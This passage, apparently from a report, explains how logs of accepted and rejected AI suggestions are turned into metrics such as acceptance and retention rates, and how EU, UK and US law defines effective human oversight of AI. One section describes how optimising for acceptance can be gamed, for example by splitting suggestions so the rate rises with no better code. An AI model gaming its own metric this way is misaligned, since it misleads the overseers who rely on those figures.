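Analysts calculate four main measures from these events.

| Measure | Definition |
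|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted / shown, or accepted / (accepted + rejected) |
| Blind rejection rate | Rejections too quick for reading / all rejections |
| Edit rate | Accepted suggestions that the person changed / all accepted |
| Retention | Accepted suggestions still in place, unedited, after a set time / all accepted |

The two versions of the acceptance rate differ when people leave suggestions unanswered. If the owner accepts 60 of 100 suggestions, rejects 20 and ignores 20, her rate is 60% when all suggestions are counted and 75% when only the ones she answered are counted.

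Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, count a rejection as blind if the programmer dismisses the suggestion within 0.3 seconds. They chose this limit because their pilot studies showed that programmers who dismissed a suggestion that fast hadn't read it.

Builders also have to decide what counts as a rejection, since people rarely press a "reject" button. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-completion model on user feedback, logs a rejection if the programmer edits something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. Another system, described below, waits for 30 seconds of inactivity. The first rule logs a rejection at ten seconds even if the programmer studies the suggestion for 12 seconds and then accepts it.

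### How the denominator changes the rate

One log can produce many different rates, as GitHub's early data on Copilot show. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, counted events for 2,047 programmers over four weeks in early 2022. An "opportunity" is a moment that the software flagged as possibly appropriate for a suggestion.

| Event | Average per programmer | Share of opportunities | Share of suggestions shown |
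|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | 13,085 | 100% | – |
| Shown | 1,872 | 14% | 100% |
| Accepted | 504 | 4% | 27% |
| Unchanged after ten minutes | 241 | 2% | 13% |

GitHub could accurately have reported either that programmers accepted 27% of suggestions or that 13% of suggestions were accepted and remained unchanged after ten minutes. Of the accepted suggestions, 65% were unchanged after 30 seconds and 48% after ten minutes. The ten-minute figure rises to 76% if it includes suggestions with small edits, up to an edit distance of about a third.

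Retention is a reliable measure only to the extent that people review what they have accepted. If the owner accepts "repairs" for the paint she used in her kitchen and never looks at the receipt again, the wrong category will count as retained for years.

A minimum display time also raises the acceptance rate. In *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale*, Murali, Maddila and colleagues (2023) reported that programmers at Meta accepted 22% of suggestions from CodeCompose, the company's internal assistant. They counted only suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 0.75 seconds, so that programmers had a chance to read them. This limit is sensible, but it makes the rate hard to compare with others. If 300 of 1,000 suggestions disappear sooner and programmers accept 154 of the rest, the rate is 22% with the limit and 15.4% without it.

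Most acceptance rates count every suggestion equally, whether it is a closing bracket or a whole function. At the software company ZoomInfo, programmers accepted 33% of Copilot's suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines, according to Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025) in *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*. They must have favoured shorter suggestions or accepted only parts of longer ones, which the 33% counts as full acceptances. By contrast, *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) reports that after Meta introduced multi-line suggestions, these made up 16% of the suggestions shown but 42% of the characters accepted.

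A team's acceptance rate depends on how the analyst averages it. ZoomInfo averages its programmers' individual rates. If one employee accepts 9 of 10 suggestions and another accepts 100 of 1,000, that average is 50%, but together they accepted 10.8% of all suggestions.

### Figures from code assistants

| Setting | Period | What people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot preview (Ziegler and colleagues) | Early 2022 | 27% of suggestions shown |
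| CodeCompose at Meta (Murali and colleagues) | 2023 | 22% of suggestions on screen for 0.75 seconds |
| Copilot at ZoomInfo (Bakal and colleagues) | November–December 2024 | 33% of suggestions shown |
| Code review in 300 open-source projects (Zhong and colleagues, below) | 2022–November 2025 | 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of human ones |
| Permission requests in Claude Code (Anthropic) | 2026 | 97% of requests |

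The first three figures are out of date because they describe older models that completed code at the cursor, and many programmers have since moved to agents. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that 15% to 20% of GitHub projects had used agents to some extent.

The best current comparison comes from code review, in which someone checks a proposed change before it enters a project. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined 278,790 review conversations. They counted a suggestion as adopted if a later edit brought the code closer to it and the edit was still there when the project merged the change, which is a stricter test than whether a user pressed Tab to accept it.

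By this test, projects adopted 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of 25,673 human ones. The gap was about as wide for suggestions that fixed defects as for those that improved style or structure, so differences in subject don't explain it. But AI reviewers proposed specific code in 57% of their conversations and people in only 21%, so people may have proposed code mainly when they were sure of it. Despite the lower rate, projects adopted about as many suggestions from AI (14,600) as from people (14,500). Developers also had to deal with some 73,000 AI suggestions that they didn't adopt.

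Rejection doesn't prove that a suggestion was wrong. Zhong and colleagues sorted 383 unadopted AI suggestions by the reason that emerged from the replies.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The suggestion was incorrect | 28.7% |
| The developer fixed the problem another way | 24.0% |
| The change was unnecessary or already made | 16.4% |
| The developer said it was fixed, but no matching edit exists | 11.2% |
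| The developer preferred another approach or style | 10.2% |
| Postponed or unclear | 9.5% |

In about a quarter of these cases, the AI had apparently pointed to something worth fixing. But the sample covers only suggestions that somebody answered, and about 85% of reviews started by an AI ended without a reply. Adoption doesn't prove quality either, since adopted AI suggestions added more lines and complexity to the code than adopted human ones.

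### Acceptance and productivity

Companies came to rely on acceptance rates partly because of GitHub's early study. Ziegler and colleagues surveyed programmers about whether Copilot made them more productive and compared the answers with dozens of usage measures. Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with how productive programmers felt, at 0.24. Retention of accepted suggestions after ten minutes had no correlation with it. They suggest that a rough draft to tinker with can be as useful as a perfect but obvious line.

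A correlation of 0.24 explains only about 6% of the differences between programmers. Most of the 17,420 people who were sent the survey didn't answer, and those who did may have liked Copilot more than the rest. Programmers can also badly misjudge their own productivity. Robbes and colleagues describe a controlled experiment by Becker and colleagues in which developers using the AI code editor Cursor believed they had finished 20% faster but had taken 19% longer. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs and spent 9% of their time cleaning up its code.

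The acceptance rate also depends on who uses the tool. ITPro's *GitHub: 30% of Copilot coding suggestions are accepted* reports that less active developers accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most experienced 26.2%. ITPro takes this to mean that beginners gained most, but they may also have been worse at spotting errors, and the rate fits both explanations. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) finds that researchers still haven't agreed on a standard measure of productivity with these tools.

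### Two reviewers with the same rate

Suppose two bookkeepers, Anna and Ben, each review 1,000 suggested categories, of which 900 are right. Anna checks every receipt and accepts exactly the 900 right suggestions. Ben doesn't look at the receipts and accepts 90% of the suggestions at random.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 900 | 810 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 0 | 90 |
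| Wrong suggestions accepted | 0 | 90 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 100 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |

Ben accepts 90 of the 100 wrong suggestions and rejects the other ten. If he replaces the right suggestions he rejects with wrong categories, at most 82% of his entries can be right, even if he corrects those ten errors. The program alone would have scored 90%.

As before, let p be the probability that a suggestion is right and a the share of right suggestions the reviewer keeps. Let d be the share of wrong suggestions the reviewer rejects. Then:

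acceptance rate = pa + (1 − p)(1 − d)

The log contains only the acceptance rate, the left side of the equation. Anna's a and d are both 100% and Ben's are 90% and 10%, yet both pairs give a 90% acceptance rate, as do many others. Even if we knew the program's accuracy, a and d would still be unknown. For example, the high approval rate in Claude Code could have meant that nearly all the requests were harmless. Only Anthropic's separate test with dangerous commands showed how rarely people refuse those.

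### Hiding suggestions that people would reject

A program can use its log to predict which suggestions people will reject and stop showing them. This reduces computation and interruptions, but it also raises the acceptance rate without improving the suggestions.

Suppose a filter cuts an email program's suggestions from 1,000 to 500.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 1,000 | 500 |
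| Accepted | 300 | 250 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 50% |
| Retained | 240 | 200 |

The rate rises by 20 points, but people keep 40 fewer suggestions. The filter may still be worth having, since they also have 500 fewer to read. It saves time overall if each of the 40 lost suggestions would have saved less than 12.5 times as long as it takes to read one (500 / 40). If reading takes two seconds, that limit is 25 seconds. A filter that hides mostly trivial completions will easily stay under the limit, but one that hides drafts of whole emails may not.

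Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, tried such a filter with nine regular users at a research centre. It predicted acceptance from signs such as typing speed, pauses and how many recent suggestions the programmer had accepted, without using the code itself. It blocked a request if the predicted chance of acceptance was 10% or less.

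Before the filter, programmers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions, or 18.4%. Afterwards they accepted 486 of 1,422, or 34.2%. But the program received 2,190 requests in the second period and blocked 768 of them. As a share of all requests, acceptance rose only from 18.4% to 22.2%.

Some of the increase probably had nothing to do with the filter. On older data held back for testing, the filter blocked 41.6% of the suggestions that programmers had rejected and 3.5% of those they had accepted. Applying those figures to the first period gives an acceptance rate of about 27%, not 34%. The experiment compared one period with the next, so it could not rule out that the programmers had got used to the tool or moved on to different work.

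A filter can also go out of date. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, trained one on 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. It predicted the programmer's decision correctly 92% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. The company's existing filter was correct only about 38% of the time on the same set, below the 50% expected from random guessing. However, one of the new filter's most important inputs was the version of the programmer's code editor, so it may need retraining after every editor update.

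### Timing

Programs can also use the log to decide when to show a suggestion. In their timing experiment, Al Awad and colleagues had a language model judge once a minute whether the programmer was writing code or debugging it. Suggestions appeared after a pause of 0.8 to 1.4 seconds for writing and 1.0 to 1.6 seconds for debugging. Within each range, the pause changed by at most 0.1 seconds at a time, becoming shorter if the programmer had accepted many suggestions in the last minute and longer if not.

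| Timing | Shown | Accepted | Blind rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every keystroke | 5,460 | 267 (4.9%) | 453 (8.7% of rejections) |
| Fixed pause | 1,225 | 189 (15.4%) | 13 (1.3%) |
| Adjusted pause | 1,032 | 192 (18.6%) | 3 (0.36%) |

The paper's summary gives a fall in blind rejections from 8.3% to 0.36%, but the first figure is a share of all suggestions and the second a share of rejections. Blind rejections fell by either measure, though this explains little of the improvement in acceptance, because the first-phase rate would have been only 5.3% without the 453 blind rejections. A more likely reason is that people who have stopped typing are more willing to consider help. Most of the gain came from simply waiting before showing suggestions. The further rise from 15.4% to 18.6% is weak evidence that adjusting the wait helps, because it comes from nine people and the phases followed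 one another.

### Training on acceptance

Some companies train their models directly on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. Cursor's completion model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Cursor releases a version of the model, collects these decisions, and trains the next version on them. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that one round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

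The method is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by giving it points for good results. Suppose the model gains three points when a programmer accepts a suggestion, loses one when the programmer rejects it, and gets none for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is q, a suggestion earns 3q − (1 − q) points on average, which is above zero only if q is more than 25%. The model therefore learns to show nothing below that level, so the choice of points works much like a filter on suggestions.

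The Tab model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests, with fewer interruptions.

Rejections are valuable for training because they contain information that accepted work lacks. GitHub found that training its model on examples of good edits couldn't teach it what makes an edit bad. GitHub added reinforcement learning with an automatic grader, which could also score the much larger amount of unlabelled code.

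### Detecting drift

A sudden fall in acceptance can mean that a model update has gone wrong or that the program is receiving a new kind of case. If reviewers normally accept 90% of 1,000 suggestions a week, chance alone will rarely push the rate below 87%, so a lower rate is a reason to look at recent cases.

Comparisons of acceptance rates over time have to allow for normal variation. Ziegler and colleagues found that American programmers accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. A company that compares a Sunday with a Monday could mistake this difference for a fault.

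This kind of alarm also works only if people check the suggestions. When the shop starts importing stock and the program misreads foreign invoices, Anna's acceptance rate will fall with the program's accuracy, but Ben's will stay at 90% even if only 60% of the suggestions are right.

### When acceptance becomes the target

A company that rewards its developers or its model for a high acceptance rate may get suggestions that are easier to accept but less useful. Ziegler and colleagues warned of this in 2022, using the example of cutting each suggestion in half and showing the second half only if the programmer accepts the first. Suppose programmers accept 30 of 100 whole suggestions. After the cut, they accept 30 of 100 first halves and then all 30 second halves. The acceptance rate rises from 30% to 46% (60 of 130) for the same code.

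GitHub later had a milder version of the problem. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company first optimised Copilot for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for the number of characters that programmers accept and keep. A newer model raised that number by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

The overall acceptance rate can rise while some users get worse suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommend checking results separately for groups such as programming language and region, and not releasing a change that improves the average but makes results worse for one group.

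Training on acceptances can also create the loop that Mitchell and her colleagues warn about. If the shop owner accepts "repairs" for every paint receipt without checking, the program assigns higher confidence to "repairs", and she has even less reason to check.

The program also gets little information about the suggestions she rejects. If she changes "repairs" to "private", the log shows that she disagreed, but nobody checks which of the two was right. The program gets no information about suggestions that a filter hides, so a filter trained only on what earlier filters let through can keep hiding useful suggestions indefinitely.

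A builder can prevent this by showing a small random sample of the suggestions the filter would hide. In the email example, the filter hid 500 suggestions, of which people would have accepted 50. If the program had shown 50 of the 500 at random, people would have accepted about five, and the builder could have estimated how many useful suggestions the filter was hiding.

### Finding out which suggestions were right

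A company can measure a reviewer's a and d by planting errors, having a second person review some cases, or waiting for the actual outcomes.

Duolingo's false cheating alerts and Anthropic's dangerous commands, both described earlier, are examples of planted errors. A bookkeeping firm could mix 50 wrong categories into a month's suggestions and remove any the reviewer accepts before they reach the accounts. If she catches 40, her detection rate d is about 80%, though with only 50 cases it could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. If she also caught 24 real errors that month, there were probably about 30 in all (24 / 0.8), so about six got through.

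This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so it is better to copy errors the program has made before than to invent new ones. Planting too many also distorts the test, because a reviewer who keeps finding errors will look more carefully than usual.

In a blind second review, a second person decides a random sample of cases without seeing the program's suggestion or the first reviewer's decision. Seeing either might anchor their judgment, as wrong mammogram ratings did for the radiologists.

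The sample should include rejected suggestions as well as accepted ones. Suppose the accountant rechecks 100 accepted and 50 rejected suggestions from each bookkeeper. She finds no mistakes in Anna's work. In Ben's, about ten of the accepted suggestions had the wrong category, and about 45 of the rejected ones were right. So 150 checks per person are enough to distinguish two bookkeepers with identical acceptance rates.

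The accountant can be wrong too, so someone should recheck the cases where she and the bookkeeper disagree. If neither knows what the paint was for, they may agree on a wrong answer.

**Outcome checks.** Later events sometimes show whether a decision was right, as when a customer complains about a wrong delivery date, a program crashes or a tax inspector rejects an expense. This evidence doesn't depend on another reviewer's opinion, but it can take years to arrive and often exists only for the option that somebody chose. A firm that needs to know sooner can monitor decisions regularly with planted errors and second reviews, and use outcomes to check whether those tests measure the right thing.

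### Loosening review in stages

A good record can justify less review. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the pilot's three stages.

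| Patients | Physician's role | Can the physician stop an error before it takes effect? |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | No, but can correct it |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | No, and will see only some errors |

The AI is a co-pilot only in the first stage. After that, it acts by itself, and the physician shifts from approving to monitoring.

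The early stages provide stronger evidence when they include more cases. If the physician finds no errors in 100 prescriptions, the AI's true error rate is probably below 3%. With no errors in 500, it is probably below 0.6%. These limits assume that the physician would have caught every error. If the physician catches only half, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%. A few planted cases, such as an invented patient who is allergic to the suggested cream, would show which limits apply.

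The weekly sample has to be large enough to reveal a change. If the AI starts making errors in 2% of cases and the physician checks 20 a week, each week's sample has only about a 33% chance of containing at least one error. That may be acceptable for mild acne creams, but it would detect errors far too slowly for a drug with dangerous side effects.

The stages that Becker's describes depend on how many patients the AI has treated. An organisation that copies the scheme should also decide in advance how low the error rate must be to move to the next stage, and how high it can be before the AI returns to full approval. A new version of the model should also return to full approval, because the earlier results came from a different system.

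## What the law requires of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, the first major law on AI, sets out what a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do. High-risk systems are either regulated products and their safety components, such as some medical devices, or systems for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

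The list doesn't cover the shop owner's bookkeeping program, but it does cover recruitment. If she buys a program to help her hire an assistant, and it ranks job applications and suggests whom to invite, both the company that sells it (the provider) and the shop owner who uses it (the deployer) have duties.

### Article 14 part by part

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change the wording of this article. Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do.

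| The overseer must be able to | Feature of the hiring program that would help | What the article leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | A list of the kinds of CV it reads badly, and an alert when its rankings suddenly change | How much the overseer has to know |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A random sample of applications that she judges before seeing the ranking | Whether awareness has to reduce over-reliance |
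| Interpret the output correctly | A plain statement of what a score of 80 means, with links to the relevant lines of the CV | Whether to show a score at all |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A field for her own choice, beside the accept button | How often people should override |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A button that halts the sending of invitations and lists those already sent | How quickly it must stop |

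The provider must enable this oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A program that suggests who to invite therefore needs a simpler stop control than one that sends the invitations itself.

Article 14 doesn't require a confidence percentage, an explanation for each suggestion or any particular acceptance rate. Those omissions are sensible because confidence displays often fail to improve decisions, and careful and careless reviewers can have the same acceptance rate. A minimum override rate would be harmful because reviewers of a very accurate program could meet it only by overriding correct suggestions.

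The article also doesn't require a person to approve each output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human "gate", without whom the system produces no decision, from a human "switch", who can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. The shift from gate to switch comes between levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale of automation.

A co-pilot's user approves or rejects each suggestion, but Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 requires corrective oversight, by someone who is prepared and able to intervene effectively. On this view, the shop owner doesn't satisfy the law merely by approving each invitation. Someone must also be able to notice if she approves everything, and change how she works. In a small shop she may have to do both jobs, which Baum and Laux treat as a problem for designers to solve. For example, the program could show her each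 month how often she departed from its ranking and how long she spent on each application.

The article's clause on automation bias specifically mentions systems that give people recommendations for their own decisions. The legislators therefore seem to have expected that the overseer would often be the person who decides.

### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

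Suppose two checkers must both confirm a match, and each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm only 9% of false matches. But if the second checker sees the first one's answer and always follows it, the figure stays at 30%. A builder should therefore hide the first answer until the second person has decided. Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more correct matches. If each checker independently confirms 90% of correct matches, both will confirm only 81%.

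EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception may remove the second check where it matters most.

### Instructions, logs and the deployer's duties

Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and how the provider measured it, and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people. The instructions must describe the oversight measures and help the deployer interpret the output.

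So the shop owner should learn how accurate the hiring program was in tests, even if it shows no confidence score for individual applicants. The figure may mislead her if her applicants differ from those in the tests. The article lets the provider choose the measure, so she might get an overall accuracy figure that doesn't show how often the program ranks a good applicant too low.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must help people identify risks and monitor the system. For biometric identification, it must record when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The article has no such minimum list for other high-risk systems, so it doesn't expressly require a hiring program to record whether the owner accepted, edited or overrode a suggestion.

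Three recent papers point to a weakness in relying on logs to comply with the EU AI Act. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that keeping a log and providing oversight are separate duties. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a bare log can meet the recording duty and still be useless as evidence that anyone could have overseen a particular decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further, arguing that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for compliance when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor handovers. A voluntary OWASP security standard, quoted in *Agentic process evidence*, is more specific than the Act. For security-critical actions that an AI initiates, it requires a record of who approved the action, when, with what parameters and with what outcome.

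The shop owner's own duties are in Article 26. She must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- follow the instructions for use and monitor how the system works;
- suspend it, and inform the provider and the authorities, if she has reason to think it presents a serious enough risk;
- keep the logs under her control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that she uses the system in decisions about them.

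If a shop owner leaves the hiring to her manager, he needs the authority to invite an applicant the program ranked last. "Support" presumably includes enough time, though the article doesn't say how much. The owner must keep the logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose makes that appropriate. An applicant may complain after six months, and without the log the owner couldn't show how she reached her decision.

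### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The July amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

One reason was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A company designing an oversight screen now has no harmonised standard to show what "effectively" means.

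Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendment, explains that systems for the listed uses already on the market before 2 December 2027 come under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A provider could therefore release a hiring program in November 2027 and avoid the requirements by making no substantial modifications. That would be hard to keep up for a co-pilot, whose provider may want to replace the underlying model every few months, though not every update will count as a substantial modification.

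### Human approval doesn't change the risk category

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, a provider can't avoid the high-risk rules by having a person approve every output. According to paragraph 70, human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because classification depends on what the provider intends the system to be used for. Human oversight is a duty that applies once a system is classified as high-risk.

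The Act does exempt systems for listed uses that do only certain limited tasks. The Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. Applied to hiring, its reading looks roughly like this:

| Exempt task | Probably exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing applications by the job applied for | Marking some applications as more useful than others |
| Improving finished human work | Making a completed rejection letter clearer | Proposing that the owner invite the rejected applicant |
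| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Showing afterwards that this year's decisions differ from last year's | Proposing an outcome for an open application |
| Preparatory task | Finding the general rules on hiring | Recommending whom to invite |

The last row matters most for co-pilots. In paragraph 108, the Commission reasons that a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case "plays a decisive role" in the decision, so producing one can't count as preparation. A co-pilot proposes an answer for the case in hand, so it will rarely qualify as preparatory if its use is on the list. A system that profiles people by evaluating things such as their performance or reliability, as a program that ranks applicants does, can't use any of the exemptions.

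Recommendations are not always decisive in practice. The Wisconsin judge described earlier rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail. But a provider has to classify its system before selling it, when it can't know how critically its customers will judge the recommendations, so a rule that depended on their behaviour would be very hard to apply.

The Commission also tries to prevent providers from splitting a system into parts that each look harmless. If several components together influence a decision about a person, the Commission assesses them as one system. This also applies to AI agents that work together.

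General-purpose assistants could be high-risk too. Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft, if a provider presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant's purpose includes those uses. A line in the terms of service excluding them isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. If the shop owner takes a general assistant that isn't high-risk and sets it up to rank applicants, she may change its intended purpose and take on the duties of a provider.

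### Tools for judges and tools for lawyers

The list of high-risk uses includes helping judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Paragraph 416 of the draft leaves out tools for the parties and their lawyers, because those people don't act on behalf of a court. A program that suggests how precedents apply to the facts therefore falls in this high-risk category if it advises a judge, but not if it is sold only to lawyers.

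Tools for lawyers and judges are treated differently because a judge's mistake becomes a ruling, while a lawyer's mistaken argument still has to convince a judge and can be answered by the other side. On this reading, a co-pilot that reviews commercial contracts for a company's lawyers would normally not be high-risk. It could still be high-risk under another heading, for instance if it also evaluated employees to recommend whom to dismiss. Even for judges, the Commission does not count programs that only search by keyword, transcribe hearings or anonymize judgments as high-risk.

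The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December.

The Commission does not appear to have issued guidance on Article 14 itself either. Its plans for 2026, listed in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, included separate guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on the duties of providers and deployers. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written a guide to human oversight, but it is based on the Act as it stood in June 2024.

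### When a person's involvement counts under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, such as refusing a loan. An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person can then usually demand that a human step in, and can contest the result.

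If a human really takes the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it doesn't count as taking the decision.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice made this harder to satisfy in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. But the German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

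The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would have had little protection, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision. Baum and Laux point out that a score can therefore be a decision in law even when a person acts on it later.

By the same reasoning, a court might treat the hiring program's ranking as the decision if the shop owner always invites the top five applicants and never reads the other applications, even though she makes the final click. The provider might also be responsible under Article 22 if it computes the rankings for its own purposes.

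The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and an acceptance rate alone couldn't prove real human involvement. A deployer could instead show what other information the reviewer looked at and cases where that information changed the outcome.

If the owner considers each applicant properly, her decisions fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the hiring program remains high-risk under the AI Act.

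### Rules in Britain and the United States

Several other laws also attach consequences to a person's involvement, and some describe it more concretely.

| Rule | What the person must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law, as amended in 2025 | Take a meaningful part in the decision | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | In force since 1 January 2026; businesses must comply with the duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 |
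| Colorado's AI Act of 2024, as passed | Review an unfavourable decision on appeal, where technically feasible | Start postponed from February to June 2026, with a replacement under debate that year |
| US law on medical software | Be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the recommendation | Law since 2016 |

The UK test requires organisations to consider how far a decision results from profiling. The test's result matters less than in the EU, because UK law now permits most fully automated decisions if people can get information about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest them. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, face tighter limits.

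California's definition is the easiest to design for. The two bookkeepers, Anna and Ben, have the same acceptance rate, but only Anna would meet the definition, because Ben doesn't analyse the suggestions. If Ben were deciding on job applications, his employer would have to treat the process as automated, which means notifying applicants and, with some exceptions, letting them opt out. A log of which documents the reviewer opened would help a business show whether the reviewer analyses the suggestions.

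Colorado's law provides for human review after a decision rather than before it, which is closer to an appeal process than to a co-pilot. Lawmakers have kept revising the law, so companies should check the current text before relying on any part of it.

US law exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The exemption depends partly on whether the user can check the software's recommendation, whereas the EU classifies systems by listed uses. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so AI that marks polyps or reads mammograms is a device however carefully the doctor reviews its output. Since January 2026, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

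### The case against relying on overseers

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, made the best-known criticism of such laws in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies require. He also argued that the reassurance they offer is dangerous, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, point to the human who checks it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and present evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public approves or rejects the proposal.

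Laux and Ruschemeier focus on the AI Act's clause about automation bias. To their knowledge, it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the legislative history barely explains why the Act names this one and no other. They identify several problems:

- The clause binds the provider, but the bias arises at the deployer's workplace. The provider controls the screen and the instructions. It doesn't control workload, fatigue or whether a manager punishes delays.
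- The clause requires awareness, which a provider may take to mean a notice on the screen. Awareness alone is weak protection, since planted errors misled even physicians who had taken an AI course.
- A provider anxious to comply may encourage people to distrust the system. The deployer and the people it decides about then bear the cost of wrongly rejected suggestions.
- Authorities will struggle to prove a breach, because one wrong decision doesn't show bias and the right answer is often unknown.

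Encouraging distrust can do harm, as the under-reliance in the knee study showed. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have preferred some human error to a shift of power to machines. That choice would be defensible, but the Act doesn't state it.

In the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) objects that nobody specifies how companies should carry out the oversight duty or how authorities should enforce it. She also cites a 404 Media report that OpenAI contractors hired to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. An overseer's competence and authority don't help if the overseer hands the work back to AI.

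### What defenders can answer

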